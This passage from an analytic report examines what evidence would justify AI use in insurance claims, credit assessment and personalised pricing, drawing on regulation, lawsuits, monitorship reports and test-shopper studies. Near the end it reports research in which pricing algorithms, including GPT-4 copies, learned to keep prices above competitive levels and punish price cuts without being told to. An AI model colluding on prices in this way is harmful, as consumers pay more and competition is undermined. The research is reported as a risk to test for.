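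In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall wrote that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the disparities, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). She therefore let one claim under the Fair Housing Act continue but dismissed others. She ruled only on the plaintiffs' allegations and did not find that the algorithms discriminate, which State Farm denies. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court refused in January 2025 to compel State Farm to provide further evidence that the plaintiffs wanted, and both sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026.

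An insurer's past decisions can be a poor baseline, since a model trained on wrongly unpaid claims could learn to repeat the mistake. Investigators at Oklahoma's insurance department found that State Farm had failed to pay roof claims properly, and the company agreed to a $45 million settlement (Monies (2026), in *State Farm to Pay $45M After Oklahoma Insurance Investigation*). By early December State Farm had also settled more than 900 customers' lawsuits over storm-damaged roofs, but the state attorney general's suit continued (Hand (2026), in *State Farm settles more than 900 lawsuits in Oklahoma*). These disputes are not evidence that State Farm's software is racially biased.

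### What regulators ask for

US states regulate most of the country's insurance, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which applies only in states that choose to issue it. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing AI that covers how they manage risks, test models and check outside suppliers. The bulletin focuses mainly on "adverse consumer outcomes", meaning decisions that harm consumers in breach of insurance standards.

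The NAIC has since developed a set of questions for regulators to use when they examine an insurer. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026. As Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* and Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) describe, the tool has four parts:

- Exhibit A measures how much the insurer uses AI.
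- Exhibit B covers governance, in either a narrative or a checklist.
- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk systems.
- Exhibit D asks about the data behind the models.

The tool is broader than the bulletin because it also covers financial risks, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. In August 2026 the NAIC renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that it is not a certification programme, a rating system or a new law. The NAIC planned to revise the tool after the pilot and expected to adopt it in November. Regulators have reason to ask about insurers' AI because, in an NAIC survey that Bailey cites, 92 per cent of health insurers used or planned to use AI, and nearly a third did not regularly test their models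 for bias.

### State limits on AI denials

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must make that decision, and the software may not rely solely on data about a group of patients. The limit on group data addresses the kind of prediction at issue in the UnitedHealth case, although federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

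Colorado's new law gives people a right to ask for "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision, where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, understand the main factors behind the output and not defer to it by default. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence, which would hardly be possible in 1.2 seconds.

But most people whose insurance claims are refused will get little from this right. The law treats an insurer as compliant if it is subject to Colorado's separate statute on unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms. It also exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy act, including health insurers, except when they make employment decisions. And like a right to appeal, a right to request review helps only those who use it.

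### Would these documents make an assurance case?

If the home insurer completed all four NAIC exhibits for its fraud software, a regulator would learn that the software exists, who oversees it, how the insurer classifies its risk and where its data come from. Test results could serve as evidence in an assurance case. But the insurer wouldn't have to state a top claim, choose a limit on delay or explain why its evidence is enough. It could report a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent without justifying the effect on the 4,900 honest people the software flags.

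The written programme under the model bulletin has a similar gap. It can show that a committee approved the software and that someone tests it every year, but a well-run committee can still approve a bad limit. Even under California's rule that clinicians decide, the insurer would need evidence that its clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

Regulators could close much of the gap without a new kind of document. The NAIC tool lets them tailor their questions, so for each high-risk system they could ask the insurer to state its limits on delay, wrongful refusal and group differences, report its results against those limits, and explain why a claimant should accept them. They could also ask for the random sample of denials, from which they would learn more than from the number of appeals.

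## What evidence would justify AI credit assessment?

Banks already gather much of the evidence that insurers would have to start collecting. They check the design of a statistical model, ask independent staff to look for faults, compare its predictions with what happened and monitor it in use. This practice, called model risk management, is the closest established one to an assurance case for any of the four uses. But its main purpose is to protect the bank, and a bank records no loss when it refuses someone who would have repaid.

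A hypothetical example can show what else a case would need. An American lender uses software to predict whether applicants will default, and the top claim in its case is that version 2 of the software is acceptable for deciding who gets a $5,000 personal loan.

### Model risk management

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the best-known American guidance. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, and a Federal Reserve letter lists SR 11-7 as superseded.

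The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk is less demanding of banks than its 2011 guidance. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined model risk as possible "adverse consequences" of decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes only "adverse financial consequences" in its definition. Read literally, the new definition covers a wrongful refusal only if it costs money. The 2011 guidance also called for banks to review each model at least once a year, while the 2026 guidance lets them decide how often to validate. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

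The guidance in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI, so it applies to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to a language model that reads applicants' bank statements. It is also mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Each part of the practice could still support a claim in the lender's case.

| What banks do | Claim it could support | What the case still needs |
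|---|---|---|
| Check the data, assumptions and method | The score rests on information suited to these loans | Reasons why applicants should accept being judged on that information |
| Have independent experts challenge the model | Capable people have looked for faults and could get them fixed | Someone who looks for harm to applicants as well as losses |
| Compare predictions with outcomes | Predicted default rates match actual ones | Results for each group, and for people the lender refused |
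| Monitor the model in use | The earlier results still hold | A warning when wrongful refusals rise, as well as when losses do |

A bank could do everything in the first column without ever stating how many creditworthy applicants it is willing to refuse.

### Ranking and calibration

Lenders usually test first whether a model ranks risky applicants above safe ones. One common measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Another measure, KS, is the largest gap at any cutoff between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who fall on the risky side.

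A lender that sets interest rates by risk needs good calibration, meaning that predicted default rates match actual ones, as well as a good ranking of borrowers. AUC and KS measure only the ranking, so they would stay the same if every predicted risk were doubled.

An overall figure for either property can hide a model's failure to distinguish between borrowers in the same group. Suppose that 1,000 permanent employees and 1,000 agency workers borrow, and that 50 of the employees and 200 of the agency workers default. The software gives every employee a risk of 5 per cent and every agency worker a risk of 20 per cent. It is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and its overall AUC of 0.67 and KS of 0.34 suggest some skill. But within each group its AUC is 0.5, because everyone in the group gets the same predicted risk. If the lender refused everyone with a predicted risk above 10 per cent,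 it would turn away every agency worker, including the four in five who would repay.

Risk scores can be calibrated across all borrowers but not within each group. Suppose the software gives 2,000 borrowers a 10 per cent risk of default and 200 of them default, as predicted. If 176 of the defaulters come from 1,600 permanent employees and 24 from 400 agency workers, the true rates are 11 and 6 per cent, and the lender would be overcharging the agency workers. The lender therefore has to report ranking, calibration and error rates for each group. Error rates will usually differ between groups with different default rates, even when the scores are calibrated.

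Some lenders accept weaker evidence. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on accounts from 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists of how American lenders test for discrimination. At one institution, staff compare a model's predictions with each group's historical default rate and consider the legal risk low if the two match. The software that gave every agency worker the same score would pass that test.

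### Applicants who never got a loan

All these measures require repayment data, which the lender has only for people it approved. Suppose 10,000 people apply. The lender refuses 4,000 and approves 6,000, of whom 300 default. Its records are consistent with every row below.

| Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | Refused applicants who would have repaid | Share of all creditworthy applicants refused |
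|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,600 | 39% |
| 20% | 3,200 | 36% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 26% |

The lender might be refusing anywhere from none to 41 per cent of creditworthy applicants. A new model trained on the same records would have the same problem. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's report on an American lending platform, notes that Upstart's data covered only loans that it had approved and applicants had accepted. If an earlier model had wrongly rated some people as high-risk, the data would contain nothing to correct the error.

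One remedy, called reject inference, is to assign each refused applicant the outcome of similar people who got loans. This adds no new information about refused applicants, and it goes wrong if the two groups differ in ways the lender didn't record, such as when a loan officer refused someone after a worrying phone call. Another remedy is to look up whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. These are real outcomes, but the people who found another lender may be more likely to repay than those who didn't, and their loans may have had different terms.

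Approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse gives a lender more convincing evidence. Suppose it approves 200 of the 4,000 at random and 40 default. It can then estimate that 20 per cent of all 4,000 would have defaulted, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. That puts the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses between 34 and 38 per cent, rather than between 0 and 41.

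If the lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each default, it loses money on any group in which more than one in seven default. At a 20 per cent default rate, it has a business reason to refuse all 4,000 people in the pool, even though 3,200 of them would repay. The trial can help find people in the pool whom the lender should approve. Suppose 50 of the 200 are agency workers and only 4 of them default. That is 8 per cent, well below one in seven. But with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 per cent, so the lender would need to lend to more agency workers before it changed its rule.

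The trial would cost the lender about $40,000. It would also leave the 40 people who default with debts and damaged credit records, while the evidence would mostly help others. To limit this harm, the lender could offer smaller loans and leave out applicants who plainly can't afford the repayments. Each protection weakens the evidence a little, since people may repay $1,000 more reliably than $5,000, and the lender would learn nothing about the applicants it left out. I still expect most lenders would learn more from a small trial like this than from any amount of reject inference.

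### Searching for a less discriminatory model

American courts use a three-step test for disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes that a lender may not have intended. They consider whether a model disadvantages a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether an alternative could meet that need with less disadvantage. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that such alternatives often exist because lenders can choose among applicants in many equally accurate ways, some of which disadvantage protected groups less than others.

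Lenders put very different amounts of effort into searching for these alternatives. Of those that Black and colleagues asked about their methods, most removed one variable at a time and retrained the model. A few trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest whose performance was within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. At many institutions, the people who build the model are not allowed to see results by race, because lawyers fear that they would use race to design it. One engineer described colleagues who were told that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it.

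Executives usually decide how much accuracy to give up, and they often choose to give up none. One interviewee described modellers whose model had a KS of 0.50 and who would reject an alternative with 0.49. The same person pointed out that lenders let a model deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 per cent before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar drop to reduce discrimination. In an assurance case, that inconsistency would be a defeater for any claim that no acceptable alternative exists.

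### The monitoring of Upstart

The most detailed public example of a search comes from Upstart, whose software uses information about borrowers' education to help assess them for banks and investors. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center objected that using this information could disadvantage communities of colour. Upstart and the two groups agreed to have Relman Colfax serve as an independent monitor.

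The monitor found that the approval impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, its threshold for starting a search for alternatives. It then varied the model's inputs and training settings and focused on two of the resulting alternatives.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better, and at least 0.90 |
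| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which Relman Colfax knew to be false. They also leave out money from applicants Upstart refused who would have repaid. The "points" come from a confidential measure that combines defaults with early repayments, so outsiders can't judge their size directly.

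The monitor had to decide how much extra error was acceptable. It estimated that the existing model's average error on fresh data had a 68 per cent chance of falling within about 10 points of its measured value. Model 2's error was within that range and Model 4's was not, so the monitor would probably have recommended Model 2.

A further experiment supported this choice. The monitor trained a simpler model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The test on later loans wasn't fully independent, because the monitor had used data up to early 2021 to decide which variables to remove. Model 2 was also about as good as the existing model at predicting defaults alone.

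Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so nobody adopted Model 2. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the 10-point approach, and the two sides never resolved that disagreement. Upstart preferred to measure the difference directly by testing both models on the same data. The monitor replied that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and that its testing may become "window-dressing". Upstart says its own method can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

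Upstart and the monitor each had part of the answer. Upstart's comparison better shows whether one model is less accurate, because both models are tested on the same borrowers and subject to the same chance variation. But with enough data it would detect differences too small to matter. The monitor's tolerance also depends on the amount of testing. With at least 15 rounds, as Upstart uses, instead of five, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would only just qualify. A tolerance stated in money would not change with the amount of testing. The invented lender could decide before the search that it will give up to 2 per cent of expected profit to narrow a gap, and defend that figure in its case.

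### When can the search stop?

A lender can always train one more model, so it needs a way to show that it has searched hard enough for a less discriminatory one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule for the simplest kind of search, in which the lender repeats the same training process with different random choices.

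The rule puts a ceiling on what the next model can be expected to gain. After *t* models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

*p* = 1 − [(*t* − 1)/α + 1]^(−1/(*t* − 1))

where α is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, for example 5 per cent. The next model can't reduce the gap between groups below zero, so its expected gain is at most *p* times the present gap. Suppose the best model so far approves one group 10 percentage points more often than another. After 61 models, *p* is about 11 per cent and the ceiling is 1.1 points. After 1,001 models it is about 0.1 points. The lender stops when the ceiling drops below the gain that would justify the cost of another model.

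In tests on three public data sets, the actual gains shrank much faster than the ceiling. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. The models' gaps often varied by about 20 percentage points, while their accuracy usually varied by less than 5, so choosing a fairer model generally meant losing little accuracy. Training cost roughly $0.00004 per model.

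A real lender shouldn't expect the same results, because Hays and colleagues trained on samples of 3,000 people. Lenders may have records on millions, and models trained on more data tend to differ less. The guarantee also covers only repetitions of one training process, so it doesn't rule out gains from dropping a variable or collecting better data about agency workers. And a model chosen as the best of hundreds may have done well partly by luck, so the lender should measure its gap again on applicants whose records weren't used in the search.

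### US rules on unequal outcomes

The legal pressure to carry out such searches has weakened. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in effect since 21 July, removes disparate impact from the regulation. The bureau now holds that the Act doesn't allow disparate impact claims. It adopted the change after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

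Federal agencies had already begun to reduce disparate-impact enforcement. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by spring the CFPB was looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The OCC's April bulletin also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had warned that a lender might break the law by keeping a variable when a comparably predictive one would discriminate less.

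Courts may reject the bureau's reading. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether judges will accept the change. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second challenge. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, the Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and states such as Colorado have their own rules.

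The change matters for evidence because lenders mostly test when someone makes them. Black and colleagues' interviewees worried more about regulators' examinations than about lawsuits, and one said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". A lender that stops searching for fairer alternatives may now be safe from the CFPB, but it can no longer support a claim that its refusals are as fair as its business needs allow.

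### Reasons for refusal

American lenders must give refused applicants the specific main reasons if they ask, and many include them in the refusal letter. Under Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually used, and it isn't enough to tell an applicant that her score was too low.

Even for a simple points system, the main reason depends on the comparison. The table shows a refused applicant's points beside two averages.

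| | Applicant | Average applicant | Average applicant who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| Payment record | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Time in job | 10 | 20 | 25 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income when compared with all applicants, and on her payment record when compared with those who just passed, by 20 points in each case. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts either comparison, so two honest lenders could give her different main reasons for the same score.

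Machine learning makes the reasons for a credit decision harder to identify, because the effect of one factor may depend on several others. Explanation software divides a score among the factors, but it can do this in more than one defensible way. A lender also cannot work out the reasons from the decisions alone. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data, although one relied on gender and the other on information such as income and tax history.

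The lender can test whether its refusal letters give the true reasons. If a letter cites two missed payments, staff can remove them from the file, run the software again and see whether the score rises enough for approval. A few hundred such checks would support a claim that the stated reasons are true, but not that the refusals are right, since the stated reason can accurately describe a bad rule. The letters are most useful when the data are wrong, because an applicant who never missed a payment will know that the lender's record is wrong.

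### Two European rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union has gone further in two cases about credit agencies, which sell scores to other companies. In one, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law allows such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with explicit consent, and generally gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. An agency therefore can't leave all the duties to its customers, and evidence of how lenders use its scores becomes important to its own assurance case.

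The other ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. The test with the missed payments would produce this kind of explanation.

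Neither ruling sets a limit on wrongful refusals or on differences between groups. But the Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests how a lender could handle evidence it wants to keep secret. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Similarly, Upstart's monitor gave the parties a confidential report and published a version without the commercially sensitive figures.

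## What evidence would justify automated pricing?

An assurance case for pricing software has to begin with why people are charged different prices, because whether a price is acceptable depends largely on that reason. A lender eventually finds out which borrowers repaid, but a shop that charges one customer $3.99 for a dozen eggs and another $4.79 has records only of who bought the eggs, so it never finds out which price was right.

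### Three reasons for different prices

A hypothetical American grocer normally charges $6 for delivery. It charges $8 to a customer 20 miles away because the drive costs more. On the evening before Thanksgiving, it charges everyone $9 because its vans are nearly full. It charges $10 to a customer whose past orders suggest that she never compares prices. The $10 fee is based on the software's estimate of her willingness to pay, meaning the most she would accept.

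| Why the fee varies | Possible top claim | What the grocer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost or risk | Differences in fees match differences in the cost of delivery | Records of driving time and fuel |
| Demand | Everyone ordering the same delivery at the same moment sees the same fee, which rises only when vans are short | Van bookings and a log of fees |
| Willingness to pay | Customers could reasonably accept fees set this way | Who pays more, who pays less and who would otherwise go without |

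A price based on cost comes closest to having a correct answer, although the grocer still has to decide how much of its warehouse rent each customer should cover. If the price rose because vans were short, booking records can confirm the shortage, but not that $9 was a fair response to it. If the price is based on willingness to pay, accuracy doesn't justify it, because a better estimate of a customer's limit lets the grocer charge her more.

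Economists have a defence of such pricing, which is that it can serve customers whom a single fee would exclude. Suppose a delivery costs the grocer $4, and 100 customers would pay up to $20 and another 100 up to $8. If everyone must pay the same fee, the grocer earns most by charging $20, and the second group goes without. Individual fees would let the second group pay $8 without raising anyone else's fee. But if the second group would pay up to $14, the most profitable single fee is $14, and everybody already gets deliveries. Individual fees would then charge the first group $6 more each, and only the grocer would gain. A case that relies on this defence needs evidence about which situation the grocer is in. It also can't rest on the assumption that customers who would pay more are richer, since some would pay more because they have a sick child and no car.

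### Four claims and how to test them

Below the top claim, the grocer could make four narrower claims. One is that its fees don't differ unlawfully between groups. To test this, it can request pairs of quotes and change only one trait, such as the customer's age, as the researchers did with CVs. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a San Francisco news outlet used this method on hotel booking sites. Its reporter changed only the browser's location and found that people in San Francisco saw higher prices than people in Phoenix for the same New York rooms. Paired quotes can miss differences based on a trait that the software infers from other information, so the grocer should also compare the average fees each group pays.

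Another claim is that the software doesn't exploit people in need. New York's city council cited a whistleblower who said a major ride company charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. The grocer could rerun its software on past orders after changing only signs of urgency, such as battery level or a request for rush delivery of infant formula. The claim fails if the fee rises while the cost and the demand for vans stay the same.

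The grocer could also claim that its software doesn't coordinate prices with rivals, and test this in a simulated market. Finally, it could claim that it describes its prices accurately, and test this with matched test shoppers who look up the same items at the same time and record every price, discount and explanation they see.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies to explain "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set prices for particular people or groups. The companies sold pricing tools or advice to other businesses. Staff summaries from the FTC (2025) drew on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey. Together these six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops and online casinos. Some tools could use a person's location, purchases,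 browsing and mouse movements.

Several intermediaries said their tools raised revenue by 2 to 5 per cent, and several said they raised margins by 1 to 4 per cent. Companies selling these tools have an incentive to report good figures, and lower costs can raise margins without any customer paying more. The staff also used hypothetical examples to illustrate the tools, and some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices. The study is therefore good evidence of what pricing software can do, but it doesn't measure how often shops use it that way. The commission voted 3–2 to let staff publish. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the majority was rushing out results based on a couple of months of documents.

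Test shoppers need to record which products appear first and who gets a coupon, as well as list prices. Two of the hypothetical examples show why. In one, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of her search results. In the other, a pharmacy withholds a discount from regular customers because they would probably buy anyway. Test shoppers who compared only the list price of one thermometer would find nothing unusual in either shop.

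On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a new inquiry into companies that deal directly with the public. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) lists Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart, and reports that each has 45 days from receiving its order to describe the data and tools it uses. The inquiry is a market study that also covers drivers' pay, and it makes no finding that any of the nine broke the law.

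### Test shoppers on Instacart and Uber

The most detailed outside test of grocery prices is Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Groundwork, an economic think tank, worked with the testing organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism group More Perfect Union. In September 2025 the three groups ran five tests on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform. In each test, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from one Safeway or Target store to their baskets at the same time and took screenshots. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 sent data complete enough to analyse.

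About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7 per cent. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost some people $114.34 and others $123.93.

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that such differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7 per cent of an annual grocery bill of $17,424. The estimate therefore compares a family that always sees high prices with one that always sees low ones. If Instacart assigned prices at random and reshuffled them between tests, much of the difference would even out.

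Instacart said that the assignment was random and used no personal or demographic data. It also said that ten retailers were running short tests to learn what customers cared about, and that most customers saw the standard price. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then explained that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge and had been testing how large the charge should be.

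The results fit Instacart's claim that prices varied at random. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. But with a sample of 193 people, they could rule out only fairly large gaps between groups. If basket prices typically vary by 2.5 per cent around their average, a comparison of two groups of 96 people would probably detect a gap of 1 per cent but usually miss one of half a per cent. Instacart could use its own records, which cover millions of orders, to determine whether smaller gaps exist.

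Random prices treat groups alike on average, but they don't make the other claims true. In one Instacart test, every shopper saw ketchup for $4.99, marked down from an "original" price that varied between shoppers from $5.29 to $5.59. A company that displayed those labels would struggle to support a claim that its disclosures were accurate. Instacart's website also acknowledged that customers did not know about the experiment. Instacart ended the programme on 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the findings became public, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

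Ride fares are harder to test because demand can change within a minute. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares in 18 states in March and April 2026. The median gap between the highest and lowest groups of fares was 42.4 per cent on 30 routes, according to BGR's *Uber And Lyft Surge Pricing Is Affecting Some Users More*. In one Florida test, one rider saw a fare of about $95 and another about $66 for the same trip (WSLS, 2026).

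Uber and Lyft deny basing fares on who the rider is and say that fares reflect a live marketplace. Changing market conditions could explain part of the gap between riders' fares, since News4JAX's *Same ride, different price* (2026) notes that some requests were a few minutes apart. Volunteers could check by requesting the same ride several times in a row. If one person's fares vary as much as the fares of different people, timing may be the cause. The companies could run a much better test by taking a past request, keeping the drivers and demand exactly as they were, and substituting another rider's data. Any change in the fare would then come from the rider's data.

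### Does risk explain insurance premiums?

Insurers are unusually well placed to justify charging different prices, because they later see what each group of customers cost them. In 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared car insurance quotes with average claims payouts in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. They found that some insurers charged up to 30 per cent more in neighbourhoods where most residents were from ethnic minorities than in other areas with similar accident costs. In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice reported in 2022 that people of colour paid on average £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. Its test shoppers found prices at least £280 higher in areas where most residents were people of colour than in mostly white areas. Crime, deprivation and accident rates did not explain the difference.

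Insurers in both countries replied that they don't use ethnicity and that prices follow risk. The American industry also objected that average payouts for a whole area may not match the risk of one company's customers. That is a fair criticism of outside studies, but each insurer has the data to check whether its prices match its own customers' risk.

Suppose drivers in area A pay $1,000 a year and claim $700 on average, while drivers in area B pay $1,300 and claim $800. The insurer pays out 70 per cent of premiums in area A and about 62 per cent in area B. If it also paid out 70 per cent in area B, the premium there would be $1,143. Risk would explain $143 of the $300 difference, and the insurer would have to justify the other $157. The calculation needs several years of claims, since one bad winter can distort the figures for a small area, and it should allow for expenses that don't rise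 with the premium.

Part of the remaining $157 could reflect customers' willingness to pay. British insurers used to raise premiums for existing customers who were unlikely to switch. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority stopped this for home and car insurance in January 2022 by requiring that renewal quotes be no higher than the price for an equivalent new customer. Even when a premium matches the average risk in an area, careful drivers pay for their neighbours' accidents, and an insurer would still have to justify that to them.

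Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, covers insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data, such as credit records. Under the law, discrimination is unfair if it produces a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group that goes beyond a reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses. An insurer that attributes a disparity to risk therefore has to show how much of the disparity risk explains, and regulators can test that claim.

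Colorado's insurance division published draft testing rules for life insurers in 2023. Insurers would estimate applicants' race and ethnicity from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. If premiums differed by at least 5 per cent and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, the insurer would have to find out which data caused it. A $59 gap on a $1,200 premium would need no further tests. That limit might be reasonable, but the draft gave no argument that customers could accept it. Separate rules on model governance have applied to life insurers since November 2023, and Colorado extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025.

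### When algorithms keep prices high

A firm could pass all these tests and still use software that weakens competition. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which simple learning programs set prices again and again. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. They still learned to charge more than competition would allow. To measure this, the economists used

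profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means that the sellers earn what they would under full competition, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopoly. If they would earn $100,000 under competition and $200,000 as a monopoly, a profit of $180,000 is a gain of 0.8. In the experiments the gain was usually between 0.7 and 0.9.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. Its rival lowered its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to high prices. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and hadn't just failed to find the competitive price.

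These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, far more than most shops could run, but language models need fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds, and prices soon rose above the competitive level. Prices were lower when the models were reminded that undercutting a rival usually sells more products, but they were still above the competitive level. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a firm should test the model and exact instructions it plans to use.

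Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because firms seldom announce when they adopt pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) inferred adoption by German petrol stations from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. In areas with two competing stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent when both did.

This is a serious problem for a case that covers only one firm. The first station to adopt the software could have measured its margins, found no increase and written an honest case. The case's top claim could have become false when the station across the road bought similar software. The invented grocer should therefore test its software against copies of itself and several other kinds of rival, force a price cut in the simulation, and list the rivals' behaviour as an assumption in its case. It can't just ask competitors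 how they set prices, because exchanging that information could be unlawful. A regulator that can see several firms' software can better judge the whole market.

A more familiar risk arises when competitors use the same pricing supplier. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used landlords' confidential data to help them keep rents high, and the two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025. A firm that buys pricing software needs evidence that the supplier doesn't use one client's private data to calculate another client's prices.

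### Disclosure laws and bans

New York State requires many businesses that set prices with personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative points out that the notice doesn't have to identify the data or show whether using it raised the price. A customer who sees the notice can't tell a discount from a surcharge, so a company's claim of accurate disclosure should commit it to telling customers more than the law requires.

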